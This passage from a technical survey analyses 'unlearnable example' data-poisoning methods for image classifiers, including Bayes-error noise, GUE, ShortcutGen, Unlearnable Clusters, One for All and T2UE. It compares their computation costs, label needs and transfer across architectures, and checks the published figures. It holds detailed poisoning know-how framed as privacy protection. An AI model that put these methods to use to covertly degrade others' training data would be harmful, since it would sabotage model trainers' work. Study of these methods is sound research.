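Here $s$ measures similarity, computed for photographs from the features of a ResNet-18. Suppose birds hold 70% of the weighted vote around an image and ships hold 30%. The best guess is "bird", and the image contributes 0.3 to the average error. If noise moves the image until the vote is even, the image contributes 0.5. The poisoner increases $\hat\beta$ with repeated gradient steps and clips the noise to the budget after each step.

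On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. The effect on a victim model depended on the mixture:

| Perturbed images | Added to a clean half | Used for the whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean half alone) | 91.16% | not applicable |
| Error-minimising noise | 92.51% | 20.50% |
| Bayes-error noise | 69.68% | 28.12% |

When half the data was clean, adding images with Bayes-error noise lowered accuracy by more than 21 points, while adding images with error-minimising noise raised it slightly. Bayes-error noise is therefore better suited to damaging someone else's model, but the trainer also has a reason to find and discard the perturbed images, which would restore accuracy to 91.16%. Error-minimising noise still did more damage when the whole training set was perturbed.

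The word "provably" in the title refers only to a theorem that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data does not fall below its starting value. The theorem does not cover accuracy on clean data, which can stay high even when the Bayes error rises. For example, giving a fifth of the training images random labels would raise the Bayes error, but the best classifier would stay the same and would still do well on clean images. Clean accuracy can also collapse when the Bayes error is low, as happens with error-minimising noise, which makes the training classes almost perfectly separable.

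The estimate is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues put the Bayes error of clean CIFAR-10 at 5.65%, but their own classifier trained on clean images misclassified only 4.88% of the test set, which should be impossible if the estimate were exact. Their theorem for mixed data also uses the clean images, although a poisoner usually can't see what else the trainer has collected.

### A limit that covers many models at once

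A measured accuracy describes one trained model, and another training run might do better. For example, in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) took a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising noise and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training images, allowing only slight changes to the weights. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%.

That is no better than training on a clean tenth of the data alone, which gave 81% in the autoregressive experiments, so the perturbed images may have contributed nothing. The experiment still shows that accurate models can lie very close to a failed one, which a single test of the failed model would not reveal.

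Wang and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on accuracy for a whole region of models:

1. Train a surrogate on the perturbed images and call its weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all the weights and measure accuracy on clean images. Repeat this many times.
3. Sort the accuracies and read off the value at the quantile
$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$
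where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Raise the value slightly to allow for the limited number of samples.

If a model's weights are drawn from a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$, centred within $\eta$ of $\hat\theta$, its clean accuracy is no higher than the limit with probability at least $q$. For $q=0.9$ and $\eta=\sigma$, the quantile is 0.989, so the limit is close to the best accuracy among the sampled models. A low limit means that models drawn from any of these Gaussians are likely to perform badly.

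Covering a larger region quickly requires many more sampled models. A limit with 99% confidence takes about 400 models at $\eta=\sigma$, but almost 9,000 at $\eta=2\sigma$. Even the larger region is small. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a typical random draw already lies about 3,300$\sigma$ from the surrogate, and moving the centre by another 2$\sigma$ adds little variety. A trainer who starts from different random weights will probably end up outside the region.

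The limit also applies to weights drawn at random, whereas a trainer chooses weights deliberately. Wang and colleagues present it as a bound on their fine-tuning attack, but a trainer with clean images could use them to train towards one of the rare accurate models that the probability $q$ does not cover.

The same idea also produces stronger noise. The method minimises the training loss averaged over many random changes to the surrogate's weights, so that the noise also works on models with similar weights. Compared with earlier noise, it lowered the certified limit by up to 18.9% on ImageNet and the measured accuracy of randomly altered classifiers by up to 54.4% on CIFAR-100. The certification works with any set of perturbed images, so a poisoner could use it to check the output of a generator such as GUE.

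## What each method costs in computation and time

Published times for perturbing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images range from a few seconds to ten days. Error-minimising noise took 0.4 hours on one graphics card, while ShortcutGen's generator took at least two hours to train and DeepConfuse's took ten days. A trained generator needs only one forward pass for each new image, so it can save time overall, even counting training, if the poisoner has enough images.

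### Counting passes through the surrogate

Most of the computation in making noise goes to running images forward through the surrogate and backpropagating gradients. A pass below means one forward and backward run on one image.

In each round of the loop by Huang and colleagues, the surrogate trains on $M$ batches of $B$ images, and the poisoner then takes $T$ PGD steps on all $n$ images. $R$ rounds therefore cost

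$$R\,(MB+Tn)$$

passes. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, one round takes 1,280 passes to train the surrogate and a million to adjust the noise. Class-wise noise takes one step on a fifth of the images, so a round costs only about 11,000 passes. The poisoner can't know $R$ in advance, because the loop runs until the error rate falls below the threshold.

Fu and colleagues wrote their own version of error-minimising noise, in which they train the surrogate on a fixed number of batches: 5,000, with 128 images in each. For each batch, they search for noise with ten PGD steps and then update the weights once. This takes 11 passes per image in the batch and about 7 million in total, as much work as seven rounds of the original loop.

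Robust error-minimising noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training, takes far more computation. Each of its ten PGD steps uses five random transformations of the image, and each transformation requires a ten-step search for the worst perturbation plus one pass to get the gradient. That is $10\times5\times11=550$ passes per image, and updating the surrogate adds another 11.

For each image in a batch, GUE needs ten passes to train the copy of the surrogate and about three more to compare the losses. Over 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, this adds up to about 32 million surrogate passes, plus the computation needed to run and update the generator.

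ShortcutGen has no inner loop, so each image in a batch needs one pass through the frozen surrogate and one through the generator. DeepConfuse trains a new surrogate in each of its 500 trials.

### Measured times for image-by-image noise

Fu and colleagues measured how long four kinds of noise took to produce, using one V100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for the 100-class ImageNet subset. The pass counts in the table follow from their settings.

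| Noise | Passes on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one V100 | ImageNet subset, four V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 7 million | 0.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Targeted adversarial | 12.5 million | 0.5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| NTGA | not comparable | 5.2 hours | 14.6 hours |
| Robust error-minimising | 359 million | 22.6 hours | 51.2 hours |

Each method took the same time on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, as expected for datasets with the same number and size of images.

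The CIFAR-10 times for the two error-minimising methods are roughly proportional to their pass counts. Robust noise needs 51 times as many passes as ordinary error-minimising noise and took about 56 times as long. The time for targeted adversarial noise probably excludes training the clean surrogate, because the 250-step search on every image already accounts for half an hour at a similar speed.

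The number of passes through the surrogate predicts running time less well on ImageNet. Robust noise needs 40 times as many passes there as ordinary error-minimising noise, but took only 13 times as long. Something other than the surrogate, perhaps loading and resizing the images, may have taken up much of the 3.9 hours for ordinary noise.

Fu and colleagues describe these as times for training the surrogate, so they may not include the final search that produces the published noise. That search would add less than a tenth to the computation on CIFAR-10 for either error-minimising method.

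*Stable Unlearnable Example* presents a kind of robust noise that takes less computation to generate. When adjusting the noise, the poisoner adds random perturbations to the image instead of searching for the worst one. The paper reports that this takes 5.78 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.6 hours for the method of Fu and colleagues, a 3.91-fold speedup.

The size of that speedup is doubtful. The 22.6-hour figure exactly matches the V100 time in the table, but the experiments in *Stable Unlearnable Example* ran on an RTX A5000, so the figure may come from the earlier paper. *Stable Unlearnable Example* also tests a variant that keeps the worst-case search when adjusting the noise but drops it when training the surrogate. This removes only 10 of the 561 passes per image, yet the variant took 15 hours instead of 22. If the full method also takes about 15 hours on the A5000, the new method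 is about two and a half times as fast.

The ImageNet times also conflict. *Stable Unlearnable Example* lists 5.2 hours for the robust noise of Fu and colleagues, but they report 51.2 hours. A copying error seems likely, because Fu and colleagues give 5.2 hours as the ImageNet time for targeted adversarial noise.

### Measured times for generators

Van Vlijmen and colleagues timed DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti, using the original code and settings for each.

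| Generator | Training time |
|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 10 days |
| ShortcutGen without augmentation | 2 hours |
| ShortcutGen with augmentation | 2.5 hours |

At ten days for 500 trials, each trial takes about 29 minutes, which is longer than a complete run of error-minimising noise took on the V100. The combined version of ShortcutGen needs both of its generators, so it takes about 4.5 hours to train.

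ShortcutGen is roughly a hundred times faster than DeepConfuse. Van Vlijmen and colleagues also call generators naturally more efficient than iterative methods, but they give no timings for iterative noise and count only the generator's forward pass, not its training. In the available timings, ShortcutGen took five to six times as long as error-minimising noise to produce its first perturbed copy of CIFAR-10, though the two methods ran on different graphics cards.

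These times are for one successful run. A poisoner also has to train a fresh model on the perturbed images to check that the noise works. Liu and colleagues train for 100 epochs to do this, which takes 5 million passes on CIFAR-10, about 70% of the computation needed to make error-minimising noise. For a DeepConfuse user, one check adds little to the total, but repeating a failed run takes another ten days.

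### The break-even number of images

Let $G$ be the time to train the generator, $c$ the time that iterative noise takes per image, and $p$ the time for one pass through the generator. The generator becomes cheaper overall once the number of images exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{G}{c-p}.$$

The 0.4 hours for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 work out at 0.029 seconds per image. If the generator's own pass takes negligible time, ShortcutGen with augmentation breaks even at

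$$N^*=\frac{9{,}000\text{ seconds}}{0.029\text{ seconds}}\approx 310{,}000\text{ images},$$

or about six times the size of CIFAR-10. DeepConfuse would need about 30 million images.

These figures are only illustrative because the generator was timed on an RTX 2080 Ti and the iterative method on a V100. They also depend on the assumption that the generator works equally well on images it did not train on.

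In the formula, iterative noise takes the same amount of computation for every image. This is roughly right for the original loop, which adjusts the noise on every image in each round, as long as the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the dataset. It is wrong if the poisoner trains the surrogate once and then reuses it.

### Reusing the surrogate on new images

Liu and colleagues argue that iterative methods are slow for a growing dataset because the owner has to regenerate all the noise whenever new images arrive. At 0.4 hours per run, the total would exceed ShortcutGen's 2.5 hours on the seventh run.

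However, the owner has little reason to do this. New noise can't protect images that are already public, because trainers may have kept the earlier versions. The owner can also keep the trained surrogate and use it to make noise for only the new images. Fu and colleagues produce their final noise this way, with a new PGD search against the finished surrogate. *Stable Unlearnable Example* does the same and reports that this final search works somewhat better than keeping the noise from the last training round.

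With a finished surrogate, ordinary error-minimising noise needs ten passes per image. The V100 handled about 4,900 passes per second in the CIFAR-10 run, so a new image would take about 0.002 seconds instead of 0.029. The surrogate's training time $S$ then becomes a fixed cost, like the generator's, and the break-even number is

$$N^*=\frac{G-S}{c_{\text{new}}-p},$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ is the time for one new image. With 2.5 hours for the generator, 0.4 hours for the surrogate and 0.002 seconds per image, this gives about 3.7 million images. Perturbing 500,000 images would take about 41 minutes with a reused surrogate, while the generator would still be training. A larger and more varied collection might need a surrogate trained for longer, which would narrow the gap.

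This calculation holds only if the reused surrogate produces effective noise for images it has never seen. The generator must meet the same condition, so the condition alone favours neither method.

Reuse saves less with robust noise because each new image still needs 550 passes, or about 0.12 seconds. A generator that produced equally robust noise would therefore save much more time per image, but training one takes a lot of computation. For the version of GUE designed to withstand adversarial training, Liu and colleagues train for 150 epochs instead of 50 and use a ten-step search to make the trainer's perturbations. If every surrogate step includes that search, training takes roughly thirty times as much computation as it does for ordinary GUE.

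The poisoner can also reduce the computation needed for robust noise by averaging over fewer transformations. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, raising the number of transformations from one to six lowered the victim model's accuracy by nearly 8 points. With ten PGD steps, using six transformations takes about 3.4 times as many passes per image as using one.

### Memory and image size

The original loop has to keep the current noise for every image between rounds. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. For the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes. The program would then have to store the noise on disk, and read and rewrite it in every PGD phase.

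The algorithm of Fu and colleagues starts each batch with new noise. Only the surrogate carries over from one batch to the next, so memory use does not grow with the dataset, but every search has to start from scratch.

A generator doesn't need to store noise. The memory-saving version of DeepConfuse adds only a second generator. GUE stores a copy of the surrogate, which takes about 45 megabytes for a ResNet-18, but doesn't store the intermediate results from the copy's ten training steps.

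Larger images take more time and memory. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. On the ImageNet subset, error-minimising noise took 15.6 card-hours (3.9 hours on four cards) for roughly 128,000 images, or about 0.44 card-seconds per image. That is 15 times as long per image as on CIFAR-10, even though Fu and colleagues reduced the search from ten steps to seven and the surrogate's training from 5,000 batches to 3,000.

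NTGA processes images in large blocks. The block size had to be reduced from 4,000 images on CIFAR-10 to 100 on ImageNet, probably to fit the GPU's memory.

All the generator times above come from CIFAR-10. The break-even number for larger images could be higher or lower, because both the training time and the saving per image would increase.

### Cheaper gradients for training a generator

Generators with the bi-level objective take longer to train than ShortcutGen because the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the generator's weights $\psi$ is hard to compute. If the surrogate's weights $\theta$ have reached a minimum of the training loss, the exact gradient is

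$$\frac{dL_{\text{clean}}}{d\psi}=-\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}L_{\text{pert}}\;v,\qquad\text{where}\quad Hv=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the surrogate's weights. For a ResNet-18, it has about $10^{14}$ entries, far too many to store, so the poisoner has to approximate $v$.

The conjugate gradient method finds $v$ iteratively and needs a product with $H$ at each step. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix takes much less computation, since $v$ is then just the gradient of the clean loss. This is equivalent to looking ahead by one training step, as DeepConfuse does, but it ignores the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as each weight changes.

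*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) proposes Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) as a compromise. KFAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's part of $H$ with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, which has 262,144 weights, the full block of $H$ would take about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. KFAC stores two 512 by 512 matrices instead, which take about 2 megabytes. The poisoner can also invert these two matrices separately instead of computing repeated products with $H$.

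Liao and colleagues trained GUE's U-Net generator on CIFAR-10 with several bi-level methods, including BOME, which GUE uses. They used a small convolutional network as the surrogate and tested the noise on the same kind of network and on a ResNet-18. They measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | Time | Small network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | not applicable | 86.89% | 92.36% |
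| Generator, conjugate gradient | 11.5 hours | 57.32% | 78.23% |
| Generator, stocBiO | 6.7 hours | 75.13% | 84.92% |
| Generator, KFAC | 3.8 hours | 22.96% | 42.33% |
| Generator, BOME | 2.2 hours | 26.34% | 48.09% |
| Error-minimising noise | under 0.5 hours | 21.83% | 32.71% |

KFAC took a third as long as the conjugate gradient method and produced much stronger noise. It took 1.6 hours longer than BOME, but its noise lowered ResNet-18 accuracy by about six more points.

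All the generators did worse than error-minimising noise on both time and accuracy, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the noise directly may still be preferable in some settings. Error-minimising noise took under 0.5 hours for 50,000 images, or at most 0.036 seconds per image. A generator trained with BOME would therefore have to process at least 220,000 images before its total time matched that of error-minimising noise, and one trained with KFAC at least 380,000. Reusing the surrogate would raise both figures.

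The ResNet-18 accuracies are much higher than the 13.25% that Liu and colleagues report for GUE with a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim. Choosing a small surrogate to save time may therefore make the noise less effective against larger victim models.

Liao and colleagues found a similar time saving when they injected 3% poisoned data instead of perturbing every image. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, KFAC cut the time from 21.5 hours to 6.2, and BOME took 5.9.

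The poisoner could speed up KFAC further by updating its matrices less often. In a different task, learning which training examples have reliable labels, Liao and colleagues updated the matrices every tenth step instead of every step. The average time per step fell from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, but the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35.

### Noise that needs no surrogate

The linearly separable noise of Yu and colleagues needs the least computation. Generating it takes a few seconds on one processor core, while error-minimising noise takes hundreds of times longer on a graphics card.

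A generator is unlikely ever to be faster overall than this noise. Even after training, it has to run each image through a deep network, which takes more computation than drawing a few random numbers. The time saved per image, $c-p$, would be negative, so no number of images could make up for the training time. Anyone who trains a generator must therefore want something other than speed, such as a way to perturb images without knowing their labels.

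## What each method needs to know about labels

A method described as "label-free" may still need labels. Van Vlijmen and colleagues use the term for ShortcutGen, yet the loss that trains its generator compares the surrogate's output with the correct label of every image. The term fits only the finished generator. A claim like this could be about any of three questions:

- Does the poisoner need labelled images to prepare the method?
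- Does the poisoner need an image's label to perturb that image?
- Does the trainer have to use the same labels as the poisoner?

| Method | Labels needed to prepare it | Label needed to perturb a new image | Trainer must use the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | yes | yes | largely |
| DeepConfuse | yes | no | largely |
| ShortcutGen | yes | no | unknown, probably |
| GUE | yes | no | unknown, probably |

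Error-minimising noise needs the label because every PGD step lowers the loss on that label. In the class-wise form, the label also determines which pattern to add. A poisoner who doesn't know the label can use a trained classifier's guess instead, but then the noise depends on how accurate the classifier is.

DeepConfuse and GUE both use labels to train a surrogate on perturbed images and to measure its loss on clean ones. Liu and colleagues' theory also allows the noise to depend on the label, but their generator does not use this option.

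Generators can also make more use of labels. VTG ties its noise to the class labels during training, and *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) builds prior information about the labels into the generator's structure.

### Perturbing a photograph without revealing its label

Suppose a patient wants to post a photograph of a mole without disclosing the diagnosis, and a website offers to add protective noise. To make error-minimising noise, the website needs the photograph's label, "melanoma" or "harmless". With GUE, the website could train a generator on other people's labelled photographs. The patient could then download the generator and add noise to the photograph without entering a diagnosis.

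This protects the patient only if the generator runs on the patient's own computer. If the patient uploads the photograph to a website, they don't have to provide the diagnosis, but the website's operator can still see the mole.

### When the generator infers the wrong class

In the noise-only test by Feng and colleagues, the classifier misclassified 27% of unseen CIFAR-10 images, though some of those errors may have been its own and not the generator's. Even if the generator makes only a few mistakes, the victim model can lower its loss by using the image as well as the noise. Suppose there are ten classes and the noise indicates the correct one for 90% of the images. A model that relies only on the noise minimises its loss by giving the indicated class a probability of 0.9 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. The correct label then gets 0.9 on most images but only 0.011 on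 those with the wrong noise. The training signal is proportional to one minus this probability, so it is 0.1 for the first group and 0.989 for the second. The second group is a tenth of the dataset but supplies about 52% of the total signal, and the model can reduce its loss on those images only by using their content or memorising them.

The generator's mistakes are likely to be on unusual images. If a melanoma looks harmless, the generator may add the noise it uses for harmless moles. If a trainer later finds out the diagnosis, the model would learn more from that photograph than from most of the others.

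Consistent mistakes about an image's class weaken the poison less than occasional ones. If the generator added dog noise to every cat image and cat noise to every dog image, the noise would still predict the label perfectly.

### When the trainer uses different labels

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) questions the assumption that the trainer and the poisoner use the same labels. A company that collects photographs from the web may label a cat "cat", "animal" or something unrelated to the species. It may also train without labels, which causes separate problems for noise made with labels.

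The noise should still work after some changes of labels. Suppose an owner has photographs of beagles, poodles, Siamese cats and Persian cats, and adds a different pattern for each breed. If a trainer merges the breeds into "dog" and "cat", each pattern still goes with only one label, so the shortcut works as before. If the owner uses only a dog pattern and a cat pattern and the trainer labels the four breeds, each pattern narrows the label to two breeds, and the model has to use the image to choose between them. If the trainer labels the photographs "indoors" and "outdoors", the pattern may not help predict the label at all.

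*Unlearnable Clusters* tests error-minimising noise, targeted adversarial noise, linearly separable noise and DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10. All four worked well when the trainer used the poisoner's labels. When the poisoner instead used labels that an ImageNet classifier predicted, the noise did not stop a model from learning the original CIFAR-10 classes.

### Unlearnable Clusters: one pattern for each group of similar images

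The method avoids labels by grouping images according to their features. The poisoner proceeds as follows:

1. Run all the images through a pretrained network and keep its features, which form a vector for each image.
2. Divide the vectors into ten clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
3. For each cluster, train a new encoder-decoder to turn random noise into a single pattern, limited to 16/255.
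4. Add that pattern to every image in the cluster.

If $C_i$ is a cluster, $\mu_{i+1}$ the centre of the next cluster and $h$ the pretrained network, the pattern $\delta_i$ minimises

$$\sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(h(x+\delta_i),\,\mu_{i+1}\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance. The pattern therefore moves images towards the features of a different cluster, and the last cluster moves towards the first. The paper calls each encoder-decoder a generator, but it doesn't take an image as input. Once trained, it supplies one fixed pattern, so the result resembles class-wise noise with clusters in place of classes.

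The pretrained network is either an ImageNet classifier or CLIP, a model trained on over 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, with matching pairs close together.

The main test covers six datasets. For the rival methods, the poisoner used labels predicted by the pretrained classifier, while the trainer used the original labels. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18.

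| Dataset | No noise | Error-minimising | DeepConfuse | Clusters, ImageNet classifier | Clusters, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37 classes) | 62.31% | 52.96% | 53.72% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Cars | 67.18% | 54.43% | 51.11% | 33.57% | 4.74% |
| Flowers | 67.18% | 50.58% | 50.94% | 35.55% | 10.07% |
| Food | 78.97% | 75.47% | 73.13% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08% | 38.48% | 34.41% | 20.38% | 3.89% |
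| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 77.76% | 74.20% | 55.12% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

(The identical clean figures for Cars and Flowers may be a copying error.)

Differences in labels don't fully explain the other methods' weak results. In the ImageNet row, the poisoner's labels came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which should have labelled most of the images correctly. Error-minimising noise still left 74.20% accuracy, whereas Huang and colleagues, using the true labels, had reduced accuracy to 12.20% on the same classes and with the same noise budget. The pretrained surrogate may have contributed to the weaker result, because it had already learned the real features. But linearly separable noise left 74.69% accuracy without any surrogate, so something else in the set-up must also have weakened the noise.

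In a second test, the trainer merged the 37 Pets classes into as few as five by turning the class names into vectors with the language model BERT and grouping them with K-means. Accuracy stayed close to random guessing throughout. Because this test only merges classes, it is less demanding than one in which the trainer regroups the images in a way that splits the original classes.

The paper also trained models on the Cars images with two commercial services, again with labels that differed from the poisoner's. On Microsoft Azure, the strongest version of the cluster noise lowered accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47%, while error-minimising noise lowered it to 44.06%. On Baidu PaddlePaddle, accuracy fell from 83.74% to 11.49% with the cluster noise and to 44.40% with error-minimising noise, so error-minimising noise is not always useless when the labels differ.

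### What the cluster patterns do to the model

Ten noise patterns are too few to identify 37 classes. If the classes were equally common, guessing the most likely class for each pattern would be right for at most 10 images in 37, or 27%. But the victim model fitted all its training images and classified over 60% of perturbed test images correctly, about the same share as a normally trained model does on clean ones. It had learned to distinguish the classes, but only in images with the noise.

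As with class-wise noise, one clean image is enough to reveal a cluster's shared pattern, so ten clean images, one from each cluster, would expose the whole dataset.

The budget is another reason for caution, since 16/255 is twice the usual limit.

### Is the clustering unstable?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, criticise the method because K-means is sensitive to its starting point and to the number of clusters, but they don't test whether this affects the noise. *Unlearnable Clusters* tests 5 to 40 clusters on Pets and finds the results "quite stable" from ten upwards. With five clusters the noise was weaker but still did more damage than the rival methods.

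The criticism about the number of clusters therefore has little support, at least on Pets. The paper does not report repeating the clustering from different starting points, so their effect remains an open question. A poisoner could check it by running K-means several times and training a model on each resulting version of the data.

Chen and colleagues argue more convincingly that the method is inconvenient, because the poisoner has to train a separate network for every cluster and the patterns are tailored to the dataset used to make them.

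### One for All: a single generator guided by text

Chen and colleagues train one noise generator on all of ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255, and then use it on other datasets without retraining. The generator takes an image together with its CLIP vector. For each training image, the poisoner repeats three steps:

1. Generate the noise, add it to the image and compute the CLIP vector $v$ of the result.
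2. Compare $v$ with the vectors of many text concepts, and select the most dissimilar concept and the five most similar ones.
3. Update the generator to move $v$ towards the dissimilar concept and away from the similar ones.

If $t_0$ is the vector of the dissimilar concept and $t_1,\dots,t_5$ are those of the similar ones, the loss is

$$d(v,t_0)-\frac{\lambda}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}d(v,t_i),$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. A photograph of a dog, for example, should move away from "dog" and "puppy" and towards something unrelated. The loss contains no class labels, and the method needs no surrogate classifier besides CLIP.

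To test it with different labels, Chen and colleagues used CLIP to turn each dataset's class names into vectors, grouped these into 20 clusters and treated each cluster as a new class. They made the noise for Unlearnable Clusters on ImageNet as well, then gave each new image the pattern of a cluster chosen using the image's CLIP vector. The victim model was a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | No noise, new labels | Unlearnable Clusters, new labels | One for All, new labels | One for All, original labels |
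|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 42.16% | 19.51% | 7.24% | 3.10% |
| Flowers | 75.67% | 62.34% | 29.58% | 15.15% |
| Cars | 56.95% | 19.98% | 19.21% | 6.69% |
| Food | 62.96% | 43.67% | 19.19% | 17.18% |
| SUN | 56.14% | 41.55% | 28.74% | 16.01% |

One for All did better on all five datasets, but only barely on Cars. With another victim model, MobileNetV2, it did much worse on Cars than Unlearnable Clusters (25.32% against 7.98%). Chen and colleagues attribute its weakness on Cars to ImageNet containing few cars and to the need to resize the images.

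Accuracy rose on every dataset when the labels changed. Some of that increase may come from having fewer classes. Random guessing scores 5% with 20 classes, and less with the 37 to 397 classes in the original datasets.

The new labels also favour the method because they come from the same CLIP text space that guided the generator, and they only merge classes. A fairer test would use labels that have little to do with the objects' names, such as where the photograph was taken.

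The comparison also tests Unlearnable Clusters under harder conditions than those in its own paper. The method normally computes its patterns from the dataset it protects, and the paper's tests used twice the noise budget.

One for All needs no class labels, but it does need text. *MUGEN* (2026), a paper on unlearnable graph data, points out that One for All and VTG both rely on descriptions of concepts or classes during optimisation. Chen and colleagues choose from the text vectors "provided by CLIP", but CLIP can turn any text into a vector and has no fixed list of concepts. Anyone repeating the work has to choose which concepts to include, and a narrow list could leave out what the images show.

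The generator is also weaker on small images. Its input must be 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR images have to be enlarged first. Its noise still lowered accuracy by 58.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, but two methods that don't need the image at this stage worked better.

### T2UE: noise from a description

*T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different privacy problem. Many owners lack the hardware to generate the noise and would have to upload their images to a service, which exposes the images they want to protect. With T2UE, the owner sends the service only a description and adds the returned noise to the images locally.

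The noise generator is an adapted text-to-image model. CLIP turns the description into a vector, which the generator combines with random numbers to produce a pattern within 8/255. Each block of the generator normalises its features, then scales and shifts them by amounts computed from the description.

To train the network, Ma and colleagues add its noise to captioned photographs from the MSCOCO dataset. A frozen CLIP model then compares every perturbed image in a batch with every caption. They update the network to lower a loss that is small when each image matches its own caption more closely than it matches the other captions. This is error-minimising noise with captions instead of class labels. The method needs images to train the network, but not to generate noise afterwards.

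On CIFAR, the poisoner inserts the class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". A fixed sentence and fixed random numbers give class-wise noise, while varying both gives sample-wise noise. Ma and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18:

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.34% | 65.98% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 11.57% | 1.07% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 15.37% | 3.21% |
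| T2UE, class-wise | 10.02% | 1.08% |
| T2UE, sample-wise | 13.76% | 1.82% |
| Linearly separable | 17.00% | 1.89% |
| Unlearnable Clusters | 79.41% | 41.38% |

T2UE matches error-minimising noise here without using the CIFAR images, but it does use their labels, as words. Linearly separable noise also needs only the label and is far simpler to make, so T2UE is most useful when there are captions and no fixed set of classes. Unlearnable Clusters may have done poorly partly because Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-18 rather than CLIP wherever a method needed a surrogate.

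Ma and colleagues didn't test T2UE with different class labels. In their closest experiment, they used another model to write varied captions for the images, then trained a CLIP-style model to find the right caption for each image. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the right caption was among the model's ten best matches for 8.1% of images when it was trained without noise and 3.0% when it was trained with noise. On the smaller Flickr8k, the figures were 5.4% and 5.6%, so the noise gave no protection by this measure. Ma and colleagues conclude that T2UE is robust to changes in the description, but the models trained without noise performed so badly that the noise had little accuracy to remove.

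With the ordinary captions, the model for Flickr30k found the right caption for 49.3% of images without noise, 18.2% with T2UE and 5.5% with error-minimising noise. T2UE, which makes noise without using the image, was therefore less effective in this test. Ma and colleagues also warn that vague or badly written descriptions may weaken the noise.

T2UE would be a poor choice for the patient with the mole. The service would never receive the photograph, but the patient would have to describe it, and an accurate description could reveal the diagnosis.

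## Transfer to other architectures and ways of training

Most of the accuracies reported so far come from tests where the surrogate and victim models were both ResNet-18s and the victim started from random weights. A real trainer may choose another architecture, start from pretrained weights or train without labels. Changing the architecture usually reduces the noise's effect only slightly, but starting from pretrained weights can remove most of it.

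### Noise made on a ResNet-18

Huang and colleagues made error-minimising noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate and tested it on four networks. Liu and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 surrogate to make GUE noise, which they tested on five networks. They compared it with DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen, presumably made with the same surrogate. VGG is an older design that stacks convolutional layers, DenseNet feeds each layer's output to many later layers, and a Wide ResNet (WRN) has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

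| Victim model | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Error-minimising, class-wise | GUE | DeepConfuse | ShortcutGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.93% | 16.42% | 13.25% | 22.74% | 24.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.89% | 13.45% | 12.97% | 20.56% | 17.35% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.25% | 14.71% | 13.71% | 21.44% | 16.59% |
| VGG-11 | 29.00% | 16.93% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-16 | not tested | not tested | 13.72% | 25.35% | 12.32% |
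| WRN-28-10 | not tested | not tested | 14.68% | 29.02% | 25.09% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that GUE transfers more stably than the other two generators, and their results support this. GUE's accuracies vary by less than two points, DeepConfuse's by more than eight and ShortcutGen's by almost thirteen.

GUE's advantage in stability over error-minimising noise is less certain. Sample-wise error-minimising noise looks unstable only because of its result on VGG-11. Its accuracies on the other three networks are within 1.4 points of each other. Liu and colleagues did not test VGG-11, but Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 23.89% for GUE on that network in *When Priors Backfire*. Class-wise error-minimising noise did better on VGG-11, lowering accuracy to 16.93%.

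VGG-11's resistance to the noise varies by dataset. On SVHN, sample-wise error-minimising noise left a VGG-11 with 35.91% accuracy and a ResNet-18 with 8.22%. On the ImageNet subset, the VGG-11 did slightly worse than the ResNet-18 (11.38% against 12.20%).

The noise sometimes harms other architectures more than the surrogate's own. ShortcutGen left a VGG-16 with half the accuracy of a ResNet-18. A poisoner who tests the noise only on the surrogate's architecture could therefore underestimate its effect as well as overestimate it.

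### Peak accuracy on other networks

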